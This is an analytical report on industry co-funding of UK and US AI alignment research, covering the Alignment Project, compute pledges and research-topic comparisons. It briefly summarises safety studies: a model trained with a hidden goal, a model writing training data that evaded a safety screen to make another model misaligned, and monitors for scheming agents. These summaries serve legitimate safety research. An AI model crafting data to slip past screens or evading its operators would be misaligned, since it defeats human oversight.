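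Only about one application in eight reached the shortlist, and about 59% of those succeeded. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, where the institute's own staff reviewed the applications. These staff are public employees, but the institute advertises that it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who may share some of their former employers' views about which problems matter. Research sponsors do not sit on the final panel, so they cannot vote for proposals they helped to write.

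Companies that help fund the programme may be able to influence selection at the second stage. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. The institute has not published those scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company scored applications or whether its scores changed a result. The guidance also asks applicants to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs", but this is a small part of one criterion, and a proposal that helps only regulators could satisfy it.

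Expert advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. Most are academics, but the UK government's list also includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. These ties don't show that an adviser influenced a grant, but publishing who withdrew from which decisions would help to establish whether any did.

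### Who owns and may publish the results

Recipients own what they invent, but the fund gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) leaves open whether a company that backs the fund could obtain such a licence. Free use by AI developers might be desirable, since an alignment method does more good if every developer adopts it. Such a licence could also give a company something of commercial value in return for its gift.

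The programme told applicants that it would decide case by case whether they needed approval to publish, depending on the project and the source of the money. It advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, publishes everything it funds. A government grant may come with no limits on publication, but applicants could not know this in advance, and the funding agreement is usually not negotiable.

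Commercial applicants are the most likely to face restrictions. They may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case an investor takes a share of the company and hopes to profit. This part of the programme is designed to select projects that are valuable to private investors.

### Does OpenAI's gift pay for extra projects?

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) does not influence how the fund selects projects and only increases the number of already vetted projects the fund can support. The fund has £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, so OpenAI's gift covers about 12 of them.

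Applicants sent their first proposals by September 2025, and full proposals were due in October. OpenAI publicly joined in February 2026, so applicants could not have written their proposals to please OpenAI unless they knew of its involvement earlier. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, so the timing doesn't show whether they influenced the proposals.

The claim that the extra money funded extra projects also requires enough good proposals. At the average grant, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the £12 million that arrived later for another 27. Each winner had to meet all five criteria, so at least 60 of the 101 full proposals must have done so. That seems plausible, since the first round had already rejected so many applications. If fewer had passed, some of the extra money could only have enlarged existing grants or funded proposals that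 fell below the standard.

The figure of twelve projects assumes grants of average size. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, so OpenAI's gift could cover six large projects or many more small ones. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's computing credits. If it includes £5 million of them, the average cash grant is about £370,000, and OpenAI's gift would cover 15 grants of that size.

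Which projects OpenAI's money officially pays for has little effect on which projects are selected. Suppose OpenAI paid only for the 12 projects it liked best. If the panel would have funded those 12 anyway, other backers' money can support the next 12 on the list, and the same 60 projects are funded. OpenAI would affect the selection only if its preferences brought in a project that the panel would otherwise have rejected.

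### What else would have to be true

Twelve more grants from this fund could add fewer than twelve projects to the field. The number added depends on what OpenAI, the other backers and the researchers would have done without the gift.

OpenAI had already funded outside alignment research without government help. It announced a $10 million grant programme in December 2023, and it contributes to the AI Safety Fund, so some of the £5.6 million might have reached outside researchers anyway. But OpenAI disbanded the team behind the 2023 programme a few months later, so the institute's fund may have revived a kind of funding that the company would otherwise have let lapse. If OpenAI took the money from its internal alignment budget, total spending on alignment did not rise, although more of it went to independent researchers.

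If OpenAI had declined to contribute, the British government might have paid for more projects itself, in which case the gift saved public money without adding research. The same applies to the other backers that joined in February. Most contributions, unlike OpenAI's, have no published figure, so outsiders cannot check whether any funder gave less once others had given more.

Researchers might also have found the money elsewhere. The winners include professors at Stanford, Yale and MIT, who have better prospects with other funders than most applicants, though they may not be among the last 12 to make the list. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to justify their need for the money and refuses to pay for activities that someone else fully funds, but its five criteria do not include whether the research would happen without the grant. It is stricter in its Challenge Fund, a separate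 scheme for AI security research. According to the institute's *Grants*, proposals to that fund should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

Suppose that, without this gift, OpenAI would have given £2.8 million to other outside alignment research, and four of the 12 projects would have won £1.8 million in total from a general science funder, which now spends that money on other subjects. Alignment research outside the companies would then have received £4.6 million, compared with £5.6 million with the gift. The gift therefore adds £1 million, enough for about two average projects. If the science funder instead spent its £1.8 million on different alignment projects, the gift would add £2.8 million, enough for about six.

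The institute could easily narrow this range by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected whether their projects went ahead with other money. If a third did, perhaps at least a third of the winning projects would have too, since the winners had stronger proposals. The institute could also ask OpenAI to share its earlier plans in confidence.

### The second round

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute and the government both promised another round of *The Alignment Project* for that summer. By August, the institute was telling researchers on the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason. It may have run short of money or staff, or decided that a different kind of grant would work better. No further round appears to have opened by the start of December.

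A lasting shortage of money now looks less likely because the government's October package for AI security includes £120 million for the institute, as Stan reported. It is unclear how much of that will go to outside researchers.

The missing second round affects the estimate of how much extra research OpenAI's gift made possible. If rejected applicants could have tried again in the summer, the gift might only have brought some projects forward by a few months. Without a second round, they would have had to find another funder or drop their projects, which suggests the gift made more extra research possible. But if the institute skipped the second round because the first had grown so large, the gift may partly have concentrated grants in one year.

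An unreliable schedule also makes the fund worse at drawing people into the field. The institute recommended projects of six to 24 months, or as short as four to six months when it paid for them directly. A mathematician who spends a year learning about alignment needs some prospect of a further grant. A company with a steady budget could influence that person's next topic more than a larger public fund that opens once.

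### Two programmes at the US National Science Foundation

The NSF has run two programmes that come closer to matched funding, but only across each programme as a whole. For one of them, the NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million in 2019 for three years of research on fairness in AI. The NSF ran the grant competition, and Amazon had no role in choosing the winners. Under the NSF's usual terms, universities can keep the rights to their inventions and researchers should publish their findings.

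The NSF's partnership with Amazon kept the company further from grant selection than the Alignment Project does, because Amazon could not score proposals at all. Amazon could still influence the agenda by agreeing to fund fairness research and not another subject. Congress sets the NSF's budget, so the agency's half probably came from money it would have spent on other research. If so, only Amazon's half could have added to total research funding, but the partnership may have moved up to $20 million into fairness research.

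In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, provided $5 million of this. If the NSF would not have run the programme alone, each charitable dollar led to three dollars of public spending on the subject. A private funder, whether or not it is a company, can therefore influence a public agenda far more than its share of the budget suggests. In this case, the influence may well have been good for alignment, since a conventional science agency might have been slow to fund it.

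### A pool without public money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a funding pool to which the four companies and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, have contributed over $10 million. An outside organisation, Meridian, administers the pool.

The AI Safety Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, without an open competition. This can be quick, but it favours people the funders or the administrator already know. The fund supports research only on versions of AI models that companies have already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rules out work on unreleased models, and probably most theory about systems that do not exist yet. The fund promises to make results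 public, which is clearer than the Alignment Project's case-by-case rule.

The fund's most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025. Three of its four company backers now support the Alignment Project, which accepts both theoretical and experimental research. Companies may be funding a wider range of work because a public body leads the project, but the two funds have different aims and the companies may have wanted to support both.

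### Pledges of computing power

Nvidia's pledge runs for five years and provides $50 million of computing a year. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes it as support for leading British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The computing should help researchers test agents and develop ways to reduce their risks, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

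One year of Nvidia's pledge is worth $50 million, or about £37 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. That is nominally more than the whole Alignment Project, but the pledge is for computing and cannot pay researchers' salaries. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that researchers will get the computing through British cloud companies that use Nvidia's technology. If Nvidia pays those companies for the capacity, the pledge will cost it money, though it may recover some when they buy more of its chips.

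Carrillo names several beneficiaries, including Imperial College London and a laboratory it founded with Oxford and University College London. Imperial had not said which of its projects would benefit. Naming institutions before any open competition leaves the important choices to them and to Nvidia. Researchers elsewhere in Britain have no published way to apply. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) also mentions planned investments in five British start-ups, so the announcement combined a gift to researchers with commercial investment.

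A five-year pledge is also harder to value because computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price falls by 30% a year. If Nvidia promised $50 million of computing each year, valued at that year's prices, the last year's share would provide about four times as much computing as the first year's. If it promised a fixed amount each year that costs $50 million today, the five years of computing would be worth about $139 million at the prices of the time, not $250 million.

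For the AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI has promised £100 million in credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The government did not say over what period it would spend its own £100 million. If it spreads that money over ten years and the companies supply their credits in two, the lab will depend heavily on the companies for the first two years and hardly at all after that.

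The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee that includes people from industry. The government has not announced whether OpenAI or Anthropic can nominate members, or who will own the lab's discoveries. OpenAI will provide model access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. If British scientists could have joined that programme anyway, this part of the pledge adds little.

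### What £100 million of credits is worth

A credit lets a researcher use a company's models or computers up to a stated value. The company sets the price, so it also sets the headline value of its gift. In a hypothetical example, a company pledges £100 million of credits to a laboratory, and supplying them costs the company 30% of the list price. The laboratory uses 40% of the credits before they expire. If the laboratory had to pay cash, it would spend at most £25 million on the same work.

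| Way of valuing the pledge | Amount |
|---|---|
| List price of all the credits | £100 million |
| Cost to the company if researchers use them all | £30 million |
| List price of the credits they use | £40 million |
| Cost to the company of the credits they use | £12 million |
| Most the laboratory would have paid for what it used | £25 million |

The £12 million is closest to what the company gave up, and the £25 million is closest to what the laboratory gained. The £100 million mostly measures how much the company was prepared to offer. If both companies' pledges to the Biosecurity Lab turned out this way, they would cost the companies £24 million and be worth £50 million to the lab, compared with £100 million from taxpayers. The announcement would still have shown two pounds of company support for each public pound.

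Credits given to researchers could cost the company much more than the supply cost its accountants record. When customers are waiting for capacity, each credit a researcher uses can displace a sale, and the cost approaches the list price. A pledge made during a shortage may therefore be generous even if the recorded cost is low.

Credits can also be worth more to researchers than their list price. A biologist might need a particular model that no competitor can replace, and would have paid far more for it if necessary. Credits also encourage experiments on the donor's models rather than a rival's, which can skew a research programme without anyone choosing its topics.

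The Alignment Project requires applicants to list materials that a collaborator supplies at cost, and does not let them claim contributions in kind as expenses. A government could apply the same approach to company pledges by publishing the list price of each contribution, its cost to the company and how much of it researchers used each year. If companies object that their costs are secret, an auditor could confirm a range in confidence.

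None of these figures measures how much of the support is additional. If the company already gave the laboratory £10 million of free credits a year, part of the pledge would continue that support, however an accountant valued the pledge.

### Who controls access to the models

The AI Security Institute depends on companies for access to their models as well as for money. Companies voluntarily let it test their most advanced models, usually before release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

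Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models either. The White House had requested this because it wanted American officials to examine new models before any foreign partner did. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cited a Politico article in which an American official explained that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

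The White House soon changed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that testing would continue. Asked in an interview whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

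The AI Security Institute later gained access to at least some of OpenAI's newest models. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so the institute had unusually deep access. The publication date does not show whether testing began before the models' release.

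In this case a foreign government intervened, whereas earlier worries about access were that companies might block embarrassing research. The companies' own wishes may have made little difference, and a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented the intervention. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could leave the Biosecurity Lab with credits it couldn't use on the models it most wanted.

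A public funder can limit the damage by asking the company to replace lost access with cash or general computing power. The computing power Nvidia provides is less at risk if the chips are in Britain and researchers run models they have already downloaded.

The institute's reliance on access may also affect how it treats the companies. It tests products from OpenAI and Anthropic while leading a fund that both support. The £5.6 million is probably too small to matter much to a body due to receive £120 million from the government, and a separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. Pre-release access is harder to replace, so the institute might hesitate to fund a project that could upset a company whose cooperation its testers need. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a grant-maker with no testing role would not face the same temptation.

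### Compared with charitable funding

Charitable funding without a match can be much larger than these pools. Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than 20 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million at OpenAI's exchange rate), the two $20 million NSF programmes and the $10 million AI Safety Fund total about $86 million, little more than half of that grant.

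Companies that support the joint pools therefore do not control most of the money for independent work on AI safety. A researcher who dislikes a joint fund's priorities may find funding elsewhere. But a large grant to one organisation does little for a professor who wants to stay at a university, and charities have their own priorities. An open competition worth £27 million may matter more to that professor than a much larger grant reserved for one organisation.

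## Which safety problems companies and joint programmes pay for

Joint funding can pull researchers towards industry priorities only if those priorities differ from everyone else's. AI developers seldom publicly rank the safety problems they care about. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in 2025, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field. Researchers have instead looked at what companies publish and what the companies gain from it.

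### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the companies. Its scope is somewhat broader than alignment because it also covers ways to stop people misusing a model. Delaney, Guest and Williams drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and put each paper in the one that fitted best.

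| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when the answers are hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
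| Power-seeking | Understand and reduce any tendency to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of AI that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Deliberately give a model a flaw in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
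| Controlling untrusted AI | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The top three categories account for 60 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives that might explain this pattern. A reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and staff. Regulation can make some research necessary, for example if a law requires companies to explain automated decisions. Some safety research also makes the product more useful. Companies have at least two of these incentives to work on training from human feedback, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful.

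Delaney and colleagues left out a fourth possible motive, the values of a company's staff and leaders. Reducing large-scale risks was an important reason for founding all three companies, but the researchers thought it was unclear how such values would affect the choice between categories. They also expected profit to matter more as the sums of money grew.

The 39% for human feedback overstates how much of the work was commercially useful at the time, because the category includes two methods that Delaney and colleagues thought were too early in development to help existing products. In debate, two copies of a model argue and a person judges which is right. The other method gives a person many AI assistants and then trains a stronger model to imitate the whole team.

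Counts of published papers also misrepresent company research, because companies don't publish everything. They may keep a method secret because competitors could use it, or because it would help people get around a model's safeguards. Sometimes nobody wants to spend time writing a paper. Concern about competitors applies most to commercially valuable work, so company research as a whole is probably more commercial than the published part. Interpretability is relatively safe to publish, which may have raised its share of published papers. Counting papers gives a small experiment the same weight as a project that occupied a large team for a year.

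### A forecast that has partly failed

Delaney and colleagues used the incentives to forecast which topics companies would keep neglecting. They named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and suggested that these might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. They did not name the control of untrusted AI, although it also had no papers, so they apparently thought companies' interest in it could grow.

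The forecast looks wrong for model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to investigate. Three found it. In another Anthropic study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. OpenAI was also planning a new misalignment research team in 2025, according to the *Shallow review*.

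The evidence is thinner for the other two topics. Google DeepMind researchers have written about multi-agent safety, for instance in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes safeguards for groups of AI agents that can do more together than any of them can alone. On safety by design, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes a system that limits what an AI agent can do with text from untrusted sources, so that instructions hidden in a web page cannot take control of it. This makes the software around the model safer but leaves the model unchanged, so it only partly fits the category. Companies have therefore done some work on both topics, but a few papers can't establish whether the topics' share of company research has grown, and nobody appears to have repeated the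 2024 count for 2025 and 2026.

Regulation may be one reason companies took up model organisms. The *Shallow review* lists SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, as an obligation for all five developers it compares, and a European Union code of practice as an obligation for four of them. Neither existed when Delaney and colleagues made their forecast. A company that has to explain how it manages severe risks needs to know whether its tests work, and one way to find out is to try them on a model with a known flaw. But staff who worry about hidden goals would want the same experiments even without a law, and Delaney and colleagues set that motive aside.

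Companies can start working on a problem soon after a public funder chooses it for being neglected. A fund that chose model organisms in 2024 because companies were ignoring them might have found, by the end of a two-year grant, that it was paying for work very similar to Anthropic's.

### Is alignment itself an industry priority?

Delaney and colleagues compared kinds of safety research with each other. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included research on products that people already use, and argued that alignment as a whole is a company priority.

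The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). With help from one of OpenAI's models, it identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (15% to 18%) than of the universities' (12% to 13%). The exact shares depend on whether the published totals for generative AI already include the safety papers.

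Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Companies' interest in bias had faded, leaving the subject to academics. In a keyword search of titles and abstracts, only 4% of company papers, and 6% of academic papers, dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI products, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright.

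Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because research on a product already in use can produce evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator. They point to cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and to nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. When companies do study how people use their products, the research can be incomplete. Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations covered users of its own app but not the businesses that build products on its models.

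If they are right, a government that funds alignment research jointly with AI companies has accepted an industry priority before anyone reads a proposal. The same money could have paid for research on medical errors or on chatbots that people find hard to stop using.

One objection is that people who fear a catastrophe would also choose alignment. If future systems could escape human control, researchers need to solve the problem before release, and studying today's customers may not help much. The AI Security Institute has no AI product to sell, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, made this case when the Alignment Project opened. He warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control" (quoted in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*).

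Strauss and colleagues' definition of alignment includes the fine-tuning and feedback training that turn a raw model into a product, so papers on making a chatbot more polite and on preventing deception can both count. This makes the dispute harder to settle, because a rise in alignment research could reflect commercial or safety motives.

The gap between companies, with 4% of their papers on these subjects, and universities, with 6%, is also too small to support the commercial explanation by itself. Academics neglected these subjects almost as much, although they had no products to protect. Part of the reason could be that companies hold the data. Strauss and colleagues note that outsiders usually cannot see conversation records, incident reports or companies' internal test results. With better access, academics might have published much more on these subjects, widening the gap. The keyword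 search may also have missed relevant papers that used other words.

For joint funding, the companies' motive matters less than whether the public shares it. Companies have reason to pay for alignment research if they fear losing control of their own models or if they want to sell them. A company worried about control wants much the same research as the public, but one focused on sales would favour problems that annoy customers today. A fund's choice of alignment over bias is therefore weak evidence of whether company money has distorted its priorities. The projects it chooses within alignment are more informative.

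### Sorting the Alignment Project's awards

Funders and winners' institutions have described at least 11 of the Alignment Project's awards, which makes a rough comparison with the companies' papers possible. The AI Security Institute described three. The others come from four sources:

- the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, which described one;
- Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, which described two;
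- the Toulouse School of Economics, which announced one in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026);
- CIFAR, a Canadian research funder that backs the project, whose four awards appear in Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

The four Canadian awards may be additional to the 60 that the institute announced.

The table lists each award under the category that best fits its main intended result, regardless of the researchers' methods. "None" means no category fits well. The last column gives another category a reasonable person might have chosen.

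| Award | Best fit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero: build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Safety by design | Honest AI |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues: design rules and memory for AI systems in use | Controlling untrusted AI | Human feedback |
| Silverstein and Ganguli: make the outcome of training easier to predict | Safety by design | None |
| ELLIS Institute: study models' ability to detect tests | Safety evaluations | Model organisms |
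| Van Roy: describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerous system | Power-seeking | None |
| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy: find out what data reflects people's honest preferences | Human feedback | – |
| Smolin and Dworczak: design interactions between people and AI | Controlling untrusted AI | Human feedback |
| Jin: prove safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Multi-agent safety | Safety by design |
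| Kong: find out whether corrective training can be trusted | Robustness | Controlling untrusted AI |
| Kahn: use simulated physics data to study how models learn | None | Interpretability |
| Jiang: estimate the risk of very rare failures | Safety evaluations | Robustness |

Several of these choices are doubtful. The ELLIS team will publish instructions for making model organisms, but mainly so that others can build tests that models do not recognise. Toulouse's announcement contains little more than a title, so the placement of Smolin and Dworczak's project is a guess. Kahn's project studies whether models learn the true structure behind their data, which resembles interpretability, but its main product is a method for generating data.

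Only two of the 11 awards are for work on human feedback, interpretability or robustness. If the awards had the same mix as the companies' papers, about eight would be. Some awards are hard to classify. Counting every award that might belong to those three categories raises the number to six, and counting only the clear cases lowers it to one. A random draw of 11 company papers would include six or fewer from those categories about one time in ten, so the difference is clear only if most of the doubtful awards are classified correctly.

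Three awards fall into the categories that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, though the count could range from one to four depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. Only three of the companies' 80 papers fall into those categories.

These 11 awards are not a random sample of the 60 or so. The AI Security Institute chose its three to show the range of the programme, and universities with active press offices are more likely to announce a grant. Strange or ambitious ideas also make better announcements than small improvements to existing methods, so the full set could be closer to companies' own work than these 11 are.

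### What companies fund outside their own walls

The AI Safety Fund, the pool without public money, is a useful contrast because four AI companies helped pay for it. Its last call covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content (text, images or other material made by AI). Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. The next table sorts their project titles by the same rule.

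| Category | Company papers (of 80) | Alignment Project (of 11) | AI Safety Fund (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety by design | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unlearning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 1 | 2 |
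| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | – | 1 | 1 |

Six of the AI Safety Fund's grants went to evaluations, most of them about biological or computer security. Morgan State University, for example, compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The grant that fits no category went to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect biological threats, which doesn't make the AI itself safer. Apollo Research's grant, for monitors that detect scheming AI agents, is the closest to the Alignment Project's concerns.

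The Alignment Project's awards are much more theoretical than the AI Safety Fund's. About six of the 11 mainly develop mathematical, statistical or economic frameworks, whereas most of the Fund's projects test or monitor existing kinds of system. A company that wanted quick help with its products would probably prefer the Fund's projects.

The AI Safety Fund's grants don't resemble the companies' own papers. Only one grant falls into the three categories that dominate company research, and two are about multi-agent safety, on which the companies had published no papers by July 2024. Companies that pool money for outside researchers evidently don't just fund more of the research they already do themselves.

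OpenAI gave a reason for this when it announced its gift to the Alignment Project. It argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders are not at a disadvantage in conceptual and theoretical work. OpenAI also wanted to support ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems.

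A fund that supports different research from what companies do themselves could be free of company influence, or it could be funding work that companies want to complement their own. The AI Safety Fund's emphasis on evaluations fits the second description. One of its aims is standardised testing by third parties, which helps developers reassure regulators and customers. Such testing also helps the public if it is demanding enough for a bad model to fail.

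The companies now have a more direct role in the fund than when it issued that call. Meridian, the outside organisation that administered the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles. That could be a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves little room for the kind of theory the Alignment Project supports.

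Nvidia's computing pledge covers an even narrower subject, the safety of AI agents. Nvidia sells the chips that AI agents run on, so it gains if people trust agents enough to use more of them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's capabilities and its safety must improve together. But a public funder might well have picked agents too. According to trend.at, cyberattacks by AI agents had set off months of public debate about the dangers of AI before the pledge. Nvidia has not published a list of projects, so nobody can yet tell whether the computing will go to making agents more reliable for customers or to controlling agents that try to evade their operators.

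### Where the difference comes from

The Alignment Project's theoretical focus probably owes more to officials than to its backers. In their introduction to the research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the officials wrote that they had deliberately picked areas that the AI safety community underrates. A fund that sets out to support neglected work will differ from company research regardless of who funds it.

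The officials' own interests also influenced the agenda. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, they admit that some topics have more detail than others largely because the institute or its collaborators had already worked on them. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised the search for provable guarantees in particular. But the agenda also refers applicants to lists of problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research for further ideas. Companies can therefore influence proposals without attending a meeting, though applicants would surely have known of such lists anyway.

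Isolating the effect of the companies' money would require comparing the Alignment Project with a version that had the same officials and topics but only public funding. The closest comparison is with the AI Security Institute's other grant schemes, for which it names no company backers. Its Challenge Fund covers cyberattacks, misuse and failures of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Another scheme supports 20 projects on the risks of AI spreading through society and its infrastructure.

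Some of those subjects are close to the ones that Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of neglecting. The institute may have divided its interests among several schemes, and the companies may have joined the one they liked best. The apparent split between purely public money for real-world harms and joint money for alignment would then reflect the backers' choices. The companies need not have changed what any scheme funded. The Challenge Fund and the AI Safety Fund also both cover cyberattacks and misuse, so those topics are not unique to industry.

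Charitable grants are another possible comparison. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Sorting those projects by the same rule would show what a large funder with nothing to sell chose to support at about the same time. The control would be imperfect because charities choose projects partly to fill gaps that companies leave.

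### Topics that are both useful and important

Even a perfect comparison of topics would be hard to interpret, because the most useful topic for a company may also be the most important one for everybody else. Jiang's award is an example. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A test with 10,000 requests would miss the problem 99% of the time, but a product that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily. A better way to estimate such rare failures would help a company avoid scandals and lawsuits, and a regulator would need the same method to decide whether the model was safe enough to release. If a company's support led more statisticians to work on this problem, research would shift towards industry's priorities, and the public would probably benefit.

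A lack of commercial appeal doesn't make a topic valuable, and Delaney and colleagues warn that neglect alone is not a reason to fund one. A funder also has to consider how promising the approach is, whether it could do harm, and who is best placed to carry it out. For example, they suggest that universities may be well suited to interpretability because it doesn't require the largest models and leads to papers, although companies already do a lot of it. A fund that avoided every topic on the companies' list would have to reject interpretability work at universities.

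Categories are also too broad to settle the question. Two projects on human feedback can differ greatly in private value if one makes a chatbot more agreeable and the other helps people supervise a system that knows more than they do. The funders' own scores for the Alignment Project's applications would be better evidence. If any companies gave scores, the AI Security Institute could compare them with those of public and charitable funders for the same proposals. If all the funders ranked the proposals in nearly the same order, company money could hardly have changed which were chosen. If companies consistently scored certain kinds of work lower, the institute could directly measure where their priorities differ from the public's and check whether those proposals went unfunded.
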